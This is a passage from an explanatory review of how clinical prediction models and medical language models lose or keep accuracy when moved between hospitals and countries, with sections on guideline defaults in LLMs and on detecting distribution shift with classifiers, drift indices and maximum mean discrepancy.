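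Even so, the foreign and local scores often ranked people differently, with an average correlation of only 0.43. Good ranking also does not guarantee accurate risk estimates. During the eight-year prediction period, 12.3% of Estonian participants were diagnosed with knee osteoarthritis, compared with 3.6% of British participants. An Estonian model would therefore probably predict risks several times too high in the UK, even though its ranking was about as useful as a British model's.

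Detrois and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which researchers trained models for 1,568 diseases on UK Biobank and applied them to participants in All of Us, an American research programme. For 86% of the diseases, the models predicted better than age and sex alone.

### From New York to Stanford

A harder test is to use a model when most of its usual inputs are missing. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of RAVEN, a model trained on about 900,000 patients of NYU Langone Health in New York. RAVEN learns to predict everything staff will record at a patient's next visit, so it can estimate the risk of many diseases without separate training for each.

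The team applied RAVEN unchanged to 2,212 patients at Stanford in California. Stanford's records use different codes and include types of data that RAVEN can't read, such as vital signs. RAVEN could use only about 25% of the rows. The team could translate 92% of the drug entries but only 29% of the diagnosis entries.

RAVEN nevertheless came close to the best locally trained model for some diseases. Its AUC for predicting a first diagnosis of hypertension within a year of leaving hospital was 0.705, compared with 0.718 for the local model. For lupus, the figures were 0.763 and 0.793. The gap was larger for coeliac disease (0.672 and 0.758) and largest for pancreatic cancer (0.786 and 0.885). The local models used much more of each patient's record, so RAVEN's missing inputs may explain part of the gap.

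These results are uncertain. Only 20 of the Stanford patients developed lupus, so the true AUC for that disease could plausibly be from 0.66 to 0.87. Gao and colleagues tested three versions of RAVEN, and the figures above come from whichever version did best for each disease. A hospital without local outcome data would not know which version to choose.

Comparing RAVEN's results in New York and at Stanford would give a misleading measure of the effect of the move, because the tasks were different. The New York test covered two years but counted only diagnoses made in the second, while the Stanford test covered only the first year after a hospital stay. The same version's AUC rose from 0.693 in New York to 0.784 at Stanford for pancreatic cancer, and fell from 0.793 to 0.686 for heart attack.

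RAVEN's predicted risks were badly calibrated even in New York. A simple adjustment, fitted to one group of New York patients, reduced the average calibration error for two-year predictions in another group from 0.0132 to 0.00085. The team's calibration tests used only New York patients, so they don't show whether the same adjustment would work at Stanford.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *GLoC-EHR*, also moved a model to Stanford without retraining, this time from a Boston hospital. It did about as well as an existing model, EHR-BERT. That is encouraging for their design, but similar performance doesn't show how much accuracy either model lost.

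### Hospitals and software within one country

A model can also lose accuracy when it is used elsewhere in the same country. In *PANCDetect*, Jin, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on American insurance claims to detect pancreatic cancer months or years before diagnosis. They matched each of the 113,518 patients who had the disease with about five people of the same age, sex and region who did not, so the model couldn't use age to tell the groups apart.

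The team then tested the model on hospital records from the University of Michigan and from OneFlorida+, a network of 72 hospitals in Florida and three nearby states. These are the results for predictions made at least six months before diagnosis. AUPRG is a version of AUPRC that adjusts for how common the outcome is.

| Records | Retrained? | AUC | AUPRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | Original model | 0.812 | 0.851 |
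| OneFlorida+ | No | 0.793 | 0.917 |
| Michigan | No | 0.711 | 0.891 |
| Michigan | Yes, with laboratory tests added | 0.927 | 0.979 |

The AUC hardly fell in OneFlorida+ but fell a lot in Michigan, where it was 0.584 for predictions five years ahead, compared with 0.735 in the claims data. Yet at six months the AUPRG rose in both places. The AUC gives equal weight to every pair of patients, while measures based on precision depend more on the patients with the highest scores. The model may be worse at ranking patients in general but better at picking out a small group at high risk.

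Jin and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to general differences between claims and hospital records, including their codes, missing data and patients. The paper's patient table suggests a more specific cause, because the link between pancreatic cancer and the number of disease codes varied between datasets. In the claims, patients with pancreatic cancer had a median of 242 disease codes, compared with 101 for the whole study group. The difference was smaller in OneFlorida+ (96 against 77) and reversed in Michigan (193 against 298).

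A model that had learned to treat a long record as a sign of cancer would therefore do reasonably well in OneFlorida+ and badly in Michigan. Michigan's hospital receives many referrals, so its cancer patients may arrive with little previous history there. This is only a possible explanation, and the Michigan figures in the paper's table conflict with its text, which describes the other patients' records as shorter in all three places.

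In *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model called EHRFlow on 815,092 patients from British general practices that used one record software system, then tested it on 53,599 patients from other practices that used another. The model predicted which clinical code would appear in a patient's record between three months and three years later.

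The correct code was among the model's top five predictions 63.8% of the time, compared with 55.4% for a version without access to the patient's earlier history and 36.8% for a transformer similar in design to Delphi-2M. Using the patient's history therefore still improved predictions in practices with different software. But the main comparison has no result for new patients in practices that used the original software, so it doesn't show how much the change in software reduced accuracy.

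The team also trained and tested EHRFlow on records from Stanford, where its best score was 30.2%. EHRFlow was about twice as accurate across two kinds of software in Britain as it was within this one American health system. Some codes are much easier to predict than others, so a raw score is a poor guide to how well a model transfers.

### What local training recovers

When Jin and colleagues retrained the claims-based pancreatic cancer model on Michigan's records, its AUC rose from 0.711 to 0.927. They also added laboratory results, which may reveal a lot about a patient with an undiagnosed cancer, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from retraining and how much from the laboratory results.

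*International validation of a pre-transplant risk assessment tool for graft survival* (Oomen, de Wall and colleagues, 2025) tested a Dutch model that predicts how long a child's transplanted kidney will last, without changing the model's inputs. The inputs are transplant registry data known before the operation, such as the ages of the child and the donor, the child's underlying disease, and whether the donor is alive.

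For ten-year kidney survival, the model's AUC was 0.77 in the Netherlands, 0.63 in Germany and 0.60 in France. When the team fitted new models in each country with the same inputs, the AUC rose to 0.73 in Germany and 0.76 in France. The inputs were therefore informative in both countries, but the weights from the Dutch data fit poorly.

This could be a real change in the relationship between donor age and outcome, because transplant practice, including how doctors choose donors, differs a lot between the two countries. Half of the Dutch donors were over 43, while half of the French donors were under 16. Living donors supplied 43% of the kidneys in the Netherlands and 19% in France.

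The Dutch weights may also have been imprecise. They came from about 220 transplants, of which roughly 50 failed, and the team tested them on only about 55 other Dutch transplants. A model fitted to so few failures could do badly abroad even if every risk factor had the same effect there.

Oomen and colleagues also trained a single model on 2,475 transplants from all the countries. Even with ten times as much data, its AUC was only 0.61 at ten years and it overestimated how many kidneys would survive, which makes the small Dutch sample a less convincing explanation. The model included country as an input, which could adjust the overall risk but would not let the effect of a donor's age differ between countries.

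Zhang (2026), in *Bridging the EHR Divide*, pretrained models on the insurance records of almost four million people in Taiwan, then trained them further on American records. In a test at a Boston hospital, Zhang compared these models with models of the same design that had no pretraining and with others pretrained on the hospital's own records.

| Outcome | Measure | No pretraining | Pretrained in Taiwan | Pretrained in Boston |
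|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 90 days | AUC | 0.888 | 0.914 | 0.924 |
| | AUPRC | 0.503 | 0.569 | 0.593 |
| Stay of at least a week | AUC | 0.785 | 0.833 | 0.855 |
| | AUPRC | 0.554 | 0.638 | 0.683 |
| Readmission within 30 days | AUC | 0.625 | 0.633 | 0.637 |
| | AUPRC | 0.413 | 0.420 | 0.421 |

Pretraining on records from Taiwan improved AUPRC about three quarters as much as pretraining on local records from Boston when predicting deaths, and about two thirds as much when predicting long stays. This is a substantial benefit, given that Taiwan has different codes, hospitals and patients. The local records were still better, although Taiwan supplied many times more patients.

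All three kinds of model learned from Boston outcomes before the test, so the results don't show how a Taiwanese model would perform there without retraining. The study did not report calibration. It also used an unusual definition of death, counting only deaths during the patient's next hospital stay, so a patient who died at home would count as a survivor.

### Do diagnoses transfer better than hospital events?

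Models that predict new diagnoses would plausibly transfer better than models that predict readmission or intensive care. Developing lupus, for example, depends mainly on biology, while admission to intensive care also depends on how many beds the hospital has and when its doctors use them.

Zhang suggests this based on a second test, at Stanford. The table compares the AUPRC of the models pretrained in Taiwan with that of the best of four published alternatives, which differs from row to row. In the first pair of columns, the models learned from 16 Stanford patients with the outcome and 16 without. In the second pair, they learned from all the available Stanford training data.

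| Outcome | Taiwan, 16 of each | Best alternative, 16 of each | Taiwan, all data | Best alternative, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.153 | 0.118 | 0.191 | 0.184 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.151 | 0.123 | 0.305 | 0.472 |
| Lupus | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.093 | 0.179 |
| High blood fats | 0.234 | 0.183 | 0.297 | 0.258 |
| Hypertension | 0.266 | 0.224 | 0.295 | 0.258 |
| Long stay | 0.355 | 0.337 | 0.517 | 0.576 |
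| Readmission | 0.243 | 0.297 | 0.343 | 0.412 |
| Intensive care | 0.090 | 0.181 | 0.138 | 0.324 |

With few local examples, the Taiwanese models did better than the alternatives for all five diseases but worse for readmission and intensive care. This is useful for a hospital that has few patients with known outcomes. With all the data, the pattern is less clear because the Taiwanese models fell well behind for pancreatic cancer and lupus.

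Zhang acknowledges that the experiments don't isolate the reason for the pattern. It may partly be that the Taiwanese models were compared with a strong local model for hospital events and often with a weaker one for diseases. The best alternative for all three hospital events was CLMBR, which its developers had pretrained on Stanford's own records. CLMBR was much weaker for some of the diseases. With all the data, it scored only 0.024 for lupus, compared with 0.093 for the Taiwanese model.

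The inputs may also matter. The Taiwanese models were trained on diagnoses, procedures and drugs. They probably had little information about vital signs or blood test results, which are likely to be more useful for predicting intensive care than for predicting lupus a year later. This gap could make a model predict intensive care poorly even if every hospital used its beds in the same way.

For readmission, the Taiwanese training data included a hospital stay only if the patient later had another one, so that the model could learn whether the next stay began within 30 days. This excluded patients who never returned. Zhang used the same rule in Boston, where the Taiwanese model did almost as well as the locally pretrained one. That result is weak evidence of successful transfer, because even local pretraining hardly improved predictions of readmission. The Stanford test used a benchmark with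 its own tasks, so some of the loss there may come from a different definition of readmission.

Other studies show that models predicting outcomes closer to biology can transfer badly too. The Dutch kidney model did, and the pancreatic cancer model lost much of its AUC in Michigan. A diagnosis in the records also depends on someone ordering a test and entering a code. The risk scores in Finland, Estonia and the UK all predicted diseases, and some matched local scores, but many did not.

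It is still plausible that models predicting diagnoses transfer better than those predicting readmission and intensive care. Testing this would require predicting both kinds of outcome from the same inputs, with the same definitions in both health systems. Researchers would run each model unchanged in the target system and compare it with a model of the same design trained there. If diagnosis models do transfer better, the gap between the transferred and local models should be consistently smaller for diagnoses.

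## Do models that read clinical text also depend on where they were trained?

A model that reads doctors' notes doesn't need two health systems to share a code list. In the Berlin test, a doctor could have used a note to describe the kinds of heart failure that had no German code. Notes also contain details that codes leave out, such as how certain a diagnosis is. Clinical language models might therefore transfer between hospitals more easily than models that read codes. But hospitals and countries also differ in how staff write notes and in the care the notes describe.

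### One phrase, two readings

British clinicians write "#" for a broken bone and "bds" for twice a day, and they often call the emergency department "A&E" where American notes have "ED". Taylor, Schofield and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Healthcare Language Model Embedding Spaces*, give these examples of how the language of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) differs from most public medical text. An unfamiliar abbreviation may simply tell a model nothing. A familiar phrase with a different local meaning can mislead it:

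| In the note | Usual British meaning | Likely American reading |
|---|---|---|
| "# left hip" | The left hip is broken | "Left hip" is an item in a list of problems |
| "Seen in surgery on Monday" | The patient visited a general practice | The patient was in an operating theatre |
| "Glucose 15" | 15 mmol/L, which is high | 15 mg/dL, which is dangerously low |

The surrounding words will often make the first two clear. The third is harder, because doctors often leave out the unit and the number is possible in either unit. A British glucose of 15 mmol/L is 270 mg/dL in American units.

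Drug names differ too. British notes use paracetamol and salbutamol where American ones use acetaminophen and albuterol. A model trained on a large part of the internet will have both names for each drug in its training data, but a small model trained on one hospital's notes may have only one.

Phrases, like codes, can indicate different things in different hospitals, partly because of the software used to write notes. Many hospitals use templates that fill in part of a note automatically. If a template enters "no chest pain" unless somebody changes it, the phrase is weak evidence that anyone asked. Doctors also copy text from earlier notes, so a fever that ended on Monday may still appear in Thursday's note. In another hospital, the same words may come from a doctor who typed them after examining the patient.

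### Why so much research uses notes from one Boston hospital

Clinical notes contain names, dates and personal stories, so hospitals rarely share them. The main exception is MIMIC, a public collection of records, stripped of identifying details, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its third version, MIMIC-III, covers 58,976 intensive care admissions between 2001 and 2012. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that privacy concerns limit the training data of the vast majority of clinical language models to MIMIC and PubMed, a database of medical research.

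European hospitals have released much less clinical text. Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, name the EU's data protection law as a major reason. They cite a review that found the United States and China were the largest providers of open clinical text. Systems that recommend drugs have a similar problem because they typically learn from structured records collected at rich hospitals, such as the MIMIC dataset (*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026)).

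If a model trained on MIMIC-III does badly on notes from a British general practice, it is hard to tell why. The cause could be the difference in country, the model's training on critically ill patients, or the age of its training notes, which were written more than a decade ago.

### From New York to Boston

NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, trained language models on its own clinical notes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) described the first, NYUTron, in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*. NYUTron is tiny by today's standards and now mainly of historical interest, but the team tested in several ways how much it depended on where it was trained.

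NYUTron learned by filling in hidden words in 7.25 million notes from four hospitals. The team then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on particular tasks. For example, they trained it to predict readmission within 30 days, using discharge notes labelled with whether the patient was readmitted. Its AUC on this task was 0.799 for notes from a later period.

The team compared the group's hospitals in Manhattan and Brooklyn. At each hospital, models fine-tuned on local notes did better than models fine-tuned on the other hospital's notes, regardless of which notes they were pretrained on. So two hospitals in the same city and group differed enough to affect the predictions.

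The source of the pretraining notes mattered less once there was plenty of local data for fine-tuning. A model pretrained on notes from the University of Florida did worse than NYUTron after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from New York. After fine-tuning on the full New York dataset, its AUC was 0.801, about the same as NYUTron's.

NYUTron was also fine-tuned on 42,180 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, where it had an AUC of 0.670 for readmission. BioClinBERT, the model from the KEEP comparison that was pretrained on the Boston hospital's notes, has the same design but reached only 0.632. NYUTron may have done better because it was pretrained on more clinical text, in which case the amount of text mattered more than which hospital it came from.

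NYUTron's performance varied at least as strikingly within NYU Langone, where its AUC was 0.901 for neurology patients and 0.680 for internal medicine patients without cancer. A hospital with more internal medicine patients would probably get a lower overall AUC even if its doctors wrote exactly like NYU Langone's. Performance also tended to be low in July, when new doctors start their training. The team speculates that these doctors write differently, but says it would need more years of data to check.

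Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at such differences in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*. Their model, ClinicLLM, starts from NYUTron's pretrained weights and predicts readmission from the notes doctors write on admission. It did worse in hospitals that had supplied fewer examples for fine-tuning, and among older patients and those with many other illnesses. Fine-tuning separately for each hospital raised the AUC by 0.25% to 11.74%, and helped most where data were scarce. This worked better than adding similar notes from other hospitals.

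Note length also affected ClinicLLM's performance. The model can read at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 400 words, so differences between hospitals' note templates could also affect how well it works. If one hospital's notes open with the doctor's assessment and another's with a long list of medicines, a model that reads only the beginning will get different information from each.

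### Lang1 without local training

NYUTron had always learned from Boston outcomes before its Boston test. Its successor, Lang1, also faced the harder test of predicting readmission there after learning only from New York outcomes. Jiang and colleagues pretrained Lang1 on 180 million notes from NYU Langone, together with a large collection of web text. They compared a version with one billion parameters with Llama 3.2 1B, a general-purpose model of similar size. These are the AUCs for readmission in MIMIC-III:

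| Fine-tuned on readmissions in | Lang1 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither city | 0.516 | 0.455 |
| New York | 0.664 | 0.608 |
| Boston | 0.677 | 0.583 |

Lang1 did almost as well when trained on New York outcomes as on Boston ones, and the difference of 0.013 is within the margin of error. Llama did better with the New York outcomes, probably because New York had about ten times as many labelled notes. When the team cut the New York data to the size of the Boston data, Llama's two results were similar.

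Lang1's AUC for readmission was about 0.77 in New York and more than 0.10 lower in Boston. The version fine-tuned in Boston did hardly better there, which suggests that much of the drop occurred because readmission is harder to predict from the Boston notes. Those notes come from intensive care patients, and only 6% of the examples are readmissions, compared with about 11% in New York. The move itself may still have lowered the AUC by more than 0.013, because the Boston version might have done better if it had been fine-tuned on as many notes as the New York version.

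This is good evidence that a clinical language model trained at one American teaching hospital can work at another. It is much weaker evidence that the model would work in Britain, where abbreviations, units and care pathways are different, and it doesn't cover other languages.

### Training on NHS text

When Taylor and colleagues started, they knew of no public language model for NHS notes. They adapted small general-purpose models to three collections of text: MIMIC-III, notes from an NHS mental health trust in Oxford, and national reports of patient safety incidents. One task was to use the text of a random note to identify which mental health team had accepted the patient.

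A general model was trained further in three ways. The first was to fill in hidden words, the second was to give similar embeddings to passages from the same document, and the third used labels such as the note writer's profession. All the adapted models did better than the general model, and the second method worked best, even with few labelled examples.

The improvement over a general model shows that clinical text from the right setting helps, but not how much of the benefit requires British text. To measure that, researchers would need to adapt one copy of a model to American mental health notes and another to the same amount of text from Oxford, then test both on new Oxford notes.

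### Misreading a note and recommending foreign care

General-purpose language models such as ChatGPT and Gemini are trained on far more varied text, so they are less likely to misinterpret "A&E" or "paracetamol". But they can interpret a patient's case correctly and still recommend what a doctor in another country would do.

Countries often recommend different care on the basis of the same research. In the United States, guidelines recommend a moderate dose of a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes. Under British guidance, doctors first estimate the patient's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, and routinely offer a statin if the risk is at least 10%. A 46-year-old woman with diabetes and a risk of 4.5% would therefore get a statin in the United States but not routinely in Britain. Countries also use different tools to estimate risk.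 *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes how American doctors estimate the risk of fractures from bone density and a tool with about ten inputs, while doctors in German-speaking countries use a tool with about fifty inputs besides bone density, age and sex.

A model that mistakes "#" for a heading needs more exposure to British notes, but more practice with abbreviations won't help a model that recommends a statin for the British woman, because that model needs British guidance. Testers can distinguish the two errors by asking for the facts of the case before asking for a recommendation. If the facts are right but the recommendation follows another country's guidance, the model has read the note correctly.

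Test designers have to make the same distinction when they adapt a benchmark for another country. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, for Japan. Replacing the American emergency number, 911, with Japan's 119 counts as a mechanical change. Cases need major edits if, for example, the right clinical action is different in Japan or the question assumes an American institution. Without those edits, the translated benchmark would reward answers that fit American practice.

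Some multilingual tests check for favouritism or prejudice, which is a separate issue. *CLINIC* (2025), for example, includes pairs of cases that differ only in a person's nationality. A Nigerian and a Japanese patient with the same illness in the same London hospital should usually get the same care, whereas a difference in the hospital's location can justify a different recommendation.

### American defaults in older models

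Bazerbachi and colleagues wrote 30 cases in which American guidelines on imaging the brain, head or spine conflicted with those of France, Britain, Canada or Europe. In suspected stroke, for instance, American protocols favour a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French ones favour early MRI. In spring 2025, the team gave the cases to three models that have since been superseded: OpenAI's o3, France's Mistral Large and China's DeepSeek R1.

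Without being told which guideline to use, each model gave the American answer in 27 of the 30 cases. That isn't necessarily an error, since the questions were in English and didn't specify a country. But when asked in French, the models still gave the American answer in 24 to 26 cases. The French and Chinese models gave it about as often as the OpenAI model.

The researchers then named the guideline they wanted. This worked fairly well for American guidelines and badly for the others:

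| Correct answers | o3 | Mistral Large | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American guideline named | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| Other guideline named | 37% | 30% | 30% |
| Other guideline named, with web search | 80% | 63% | 50% |
| Other guideline attached in full | 90% | 80% | 87% |

The models could evidently apply foreign guidelines when given the text, so the problem was mostly that they didn't recall what those guidelines recommend. Part of the improvement may have come from how the team accessed the models, which was directly for the first two rows and through the companies' public websites for the last two. The cases also involve conflicting guidelines, so the results don't show how often a doctor would meet the problem in ordinary work.

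MedGemma 1.5, a specialised medical model that Google released in January 2026, did no better. Of the 30 English cases, it gave the American answer in 19, the other country's answer in none, and an answer that followed neither guideline in 11. It is a much smaller model, so this may reflect its limited ability as well as its training text.

Bazerbachi and colleagues attribute the American default mainly to training text, which is mostly English and, in medicine, heavily American. They cite a study of 77 lung cancer guidelines in which American research made up 30.6% of the citations, while no other country's research reached 15%, even in that country's own guidelines. They also suspect that many of the people who rate models' answers during training apply American norms. *Location Not Found* (2026) reports that multilingual models show an American default on general questions too, especially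 those about government and infrastructure.

Whether the default matters depends on the decision. *GP or ChatGPT* compared general practitioners with older language models on 24 cases about antibiotics. The models chose an antibiotic about as accurately as the doctors, regardless of country. The same kinds of antibiotic work everywhere. The models did worse when a question needed country-specific detail, and the doctors were more reliable at citing and applying their national guidelines.

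Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, tested eight models on 32,155 recommendations from nine countries and regions and two international organisations. For each recommendation, they wrote a conversation in which a doctor applies it, cut the conversation off just before that point, and had the model continue. GPT-5 followed the recommendation 63% of the time, and the weakest model did so 22% of the time. All eight models date from August 2025 or earlier.

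In a separate task, the models had to identify the recommendation in the full conversation and name the guideline it came from. GPT-5 was the best at naming guidelines from most places, but DeepSeek and Qwen models were better at naming those from mainland China. A model's origin seems to affect which guidelines it can recall, even though DeepSeek's advice on imaging was as close to American recommendations as the other models' advice was.

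### Does stating the country help?

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), from Google, is the most recent large test. The researchers used BMJ Best Practice, a British reference work for clinicians that has American and international editions. They found recommendations that differed between the editions and turned them into 731 pairs of cases, each with one American and one international case. They stated the region in every question.

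The team tested seven Gemini models, from Gemini 3 Flash to the recent Gemini 3.8 Flash and including two smaller "Lite" models. These are the average shares of answers that followed the right edition:

| Information given to the model | American cases | International cases | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region only | 69% | 58% | 11 |
| Region and web search | 69% | 62% | 7 |
| Region and the right edition's text | 82% | 77% | 5 |

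Even when told the region, the models sometimes adopted local vocabulary, such as NHS pathways or a 999 ambulance, while still applying criteria more typical of the United States. A doctor could easily mistake such an answer for British advice. Web search helped with the international cases, though it sometimes turned up American or outdated pages. Attaching the wrong edition made the answers worse than attaching nothing, so a hospital that attaches documents has to choose them carefully.

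The 11-point gap probably overstates the American default. About five points remained when the models had the correct text, which suggests that some international cases were harder to answer. For most of the standard Flash models, the correct text largely closed the gap. Gemini models also wrote the cases and graded the answers. The grader agreed exactly with physicians on 89% of 200 answers, but those answers came from a set based on the American edition.

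In another test, stating the country changed the advice dramatically. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described a 38-year-old with two weeks of headache, worsening vision and morning nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which newer versions have since replaced. Wong asked in six languages, 30 times each, and recorded how often the model recommended the emergency room instead of a doctor's appointment:

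| Language | No location given | Patient in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the symptoms as almost equally severe in every language, so it had apparently interpreted them correctly. Translating the Japanese question into English raised the rate from 0% to 37%, and placing the patient in Tokyo in the English question lowered it from 30% to 7%. Wong concludes that the model infers where the patient lives from the language of the question, then applies that country's habits. This could harm a Hindi speaker in San Francisco who doesn't mention the city.

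That explanation is probably incomplete. If language mattered only as a clue to location, the rates should have been the same once every question placed the patient in the United States, but they ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese. Small differences in wording may have contributed, as no medical professionals or other native speakers checked that the six versions were equivalent. The study also used a single set of symptoms and had no doctors' answers for comparison, so it can't show which advice was right for which country.

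The results for the two Google models are compatible, because Wong measured only whether the advice changed, while Bergamaschi and colleagues checked it against a reference. A model's advice can change a great deal with the patient's location and still not follow the local guideline.

Most of this evidence concerns rich countries. BMJ's international edition draws mainly on American, British, European and Australasian guidelines, so following it would not guarantee suitable advice in Peru or Kenya. The review *Prompt engineering for single-best-answer multiple-choice questions in licensing examinations* mentions that ChatGPT occasionally included North American treatments in its answers to Peru's medical licensing exam. Even the right guideline may not be enough in poorer countries, because the recommended drug may be unavailable or too expensive. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in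 Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* therefore examines whether a language model can learn local prescribing from clinicians' notes and refer uncertain cases to a clinician.

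## Can a mismatch be detected before outcomes are known?

From the first day, a hospital can compare a model's inputs with those in the source system, but it has to wait for its own patients' outcomes to test the model on them. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) follows four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation. Outcomes for a model that predicted transfer to intensive care arrived within one to three days, but the confirmed diagnoses for another model took two to eight weeks. For a model that predicts dementia within five years, the wait is five years.

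### Counting codes and gaps

The simplest check is to count how many of the model's inputs exist in the target system's records. In the Berlin test of the amyloidosis model, 640 of the 1,872 inputs did. A low share means the model will have less information than it had in training, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the model will lose. RAVEN could use only about a quarter of the rows in Stanford's records and still performed nearly as well as local models for some diseases.

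The count is more useful if it reflects how much each input matters to the model. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, trained a model on 153,821 hospital stays in Kansas to predict sudden kidney damage within 48 hours. Only 1,933 of the 38,920 variables in the Kansas data also existed at all five other American health systems in the study. Many of the missing variables may have mattered little, but one was the model's second most important input, a code for an injectable form of the antibiotic vancomycin. The other systems coded the drug at different levels of detail, although all six had converted their records to a common data model.

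The next step is to compare how often each code appears and how often each field is empty. A difference in a code's frequency could come from patients, recording or care, while empty fields point more directly to recording. The European Injury Database, for example, has a field for whether patients who attend an emergency department after self-harm have harmed themselves before. Giustini, Pitidis and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting documented prior intentional self-harm in emergency departments*, found that the answer was "unknown" in every record from the Netherlands, Denmark and Slovenia, in 96.9% of those from Sweden and in 9.5% of those from Romania. When staff gave an answer, it was "yes" 97.1% of the time in Sweden and 32.1% in Romania. Swedish staff probably fill in the field mainly when they know of an earlier episode.

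Some differences will appear by chance. If an analyst compares 1,000 codes at a 5% significance threshold, about 50 will seem to differ even if the two systems are the same. Small samples also cause false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested the population stability index, a popular measure that sorts values into bins and adds up (p − q) × ln(p/q), where p and q are the shares of new and old records in each bin. Singh used American income data to simulate 30 days without any real change. With 50 records a day, the index raised an alarm every day. With 200, it raised one on an average of 1.6 of the 30 days, and with 300, it raised none.

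### Training a classifier to recognise the system

Comparing codes one by one misses differences in how they combine. Analysts can look for these differences by training a classifier on records from the source and target systems to predict which system each record came from, then testing it on new records. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the test has not detected a difference between the two systems' inputs.

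Giustini and colleagues used a classifier to identify which of 15 countries a patient's record came from. It had the same 14 inputs, such as age, place and type of injury, as their main model, which predicted whether a record documented earlier self-harm, with "unknown" counted as no. The team deliberately left country out of the inputs, but the classifier still identified it correctly for 95.3% of records. Giustini and colleagues compare this with 6.7% for random guessing. Always answering "Sweden" is a tougher comparison, but would be right for only about a third of the records.

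The most predictive codes were those for the object involved, the patient's activity and the mechanism of injury. The team attributes this to national coding practices. The classifier's results can't confirm that explanation, because the circumstances of injuries may also differ between countries.

The self-harm model had an AUC of 0.800 on new records from the countries that supplied its training data. When the team held out whole countries from training, the average AUC was 0.658. Recognising the country probably helped in the first test, because the share of records with documented earlier self-harm ranged from 3.0% in Sweden to 41.5% in Spain. A model could rank Spanish patients above Swedish ones by country alone, much as the X-ray network used the hospital to predict pneumonia. Adding the year of attendance as an input similarly raised the AUC in the training countries to 0.810 but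 lowered it in the held-out countries to 0.646.

The country is unlikely to explain the whole gap. When the team trained the model on records from before 2020 and tested it on later ones, the AUC was 0.674, almost as low as in new countries. Calculating the AUC within each country would show how much of the original 0.800 came from telling countries apart.

If a classifier can tell the two datasets apart, their inputs differ, but the difference may be harmless. For example, the classifier could be relying on a code for a local form that the risk model ignores. Analysts should therefore check whether the inputs most useful to the classifier are also important to the risk model. In the injury data, the patient's activity was important to both.

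A classifier's failure to detect a change is weak evidence that nothing has changed. In Singh's tests, a simple classifier gave few false alarms with 200 records a day, but it detected even the larger changes on at most 46% of days.

### Measuring the distance between two systems

Another approach is to express the difference between the systems as a distance. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity score k for any two records, which is usually 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are very different. If x and x′ are random source patients and y and y′ are random target patients, then:

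MMD² = average k(x,x′) + average k(y,y′) − 2 × average k(x,y)

One measure of the distance between two systems' records is the average similarity between pairs of records within the source system, plus the same average within the target system, minus twice the average similarity between records from the two systems. If the systems have the same mix of records, all three averages are equal and the distance is zero.

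Suppose each record shows only whether a patient has one particular code, which 20% of source patients and 60% of target patients have. Let k be 1 if two patients' records match and 0 if they don't. The records of two randomly chosen source patients match 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²), those of two target patients 52% of the time, and those of one patient from each system 44% of the time. MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.32.

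Even two random samples from the same health system will differ slightly. To allow for this, analysts shuffle the patients between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

The result depends heavily on the choice of k. With a standard choice, Singh's MMD test almost never detected increases in age of up to 20 years when the other variables stayed the same. A model that relied on age could make serious errors after such a change.

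Song and colleagues adapted maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to predict how much accuracy their kidney model would lose in each of the other five health systems. They calculated a distance for each variable and gave more weight to the variables that mattered most to the model. If a variable was missing, they filled it with extreme values to make the distance larger. For moderate or severe kidney injury, the model's AUC was 0.81 in Kansas and between 0.68 and 0.80 elsewhere.

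With only the most important variable, the distance had a correlation of 0.15 with the loss of AUC. With the top 13, the correlation was 0.95, and the best-fitting line was:

loss of AUC = −0.018 + 0.344 × distance

A distance of 0.3 would predict a loss of about 0.085. A new hospital could get this estimate by supplying data on 13 variables, without any outcome data.

The correlation of 0.95 probably makes the method look better than it is. It is based on only five target systems, and the team chose 13 variables because that number gave the highest correlation in those same systems. When the team repeated the analysis with each of the six systems as the source and with three types of model, the correlation was above 0.9 for 16 of the 18 models, but the slope of the line varied. The average slope was 0.257 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.44), so a distance of 0.3 could mean a loss of about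 0.01 or about 0.12. Fitting the line also requires outcomes from several hospitals, and a line from six American systems may not hold in another country.

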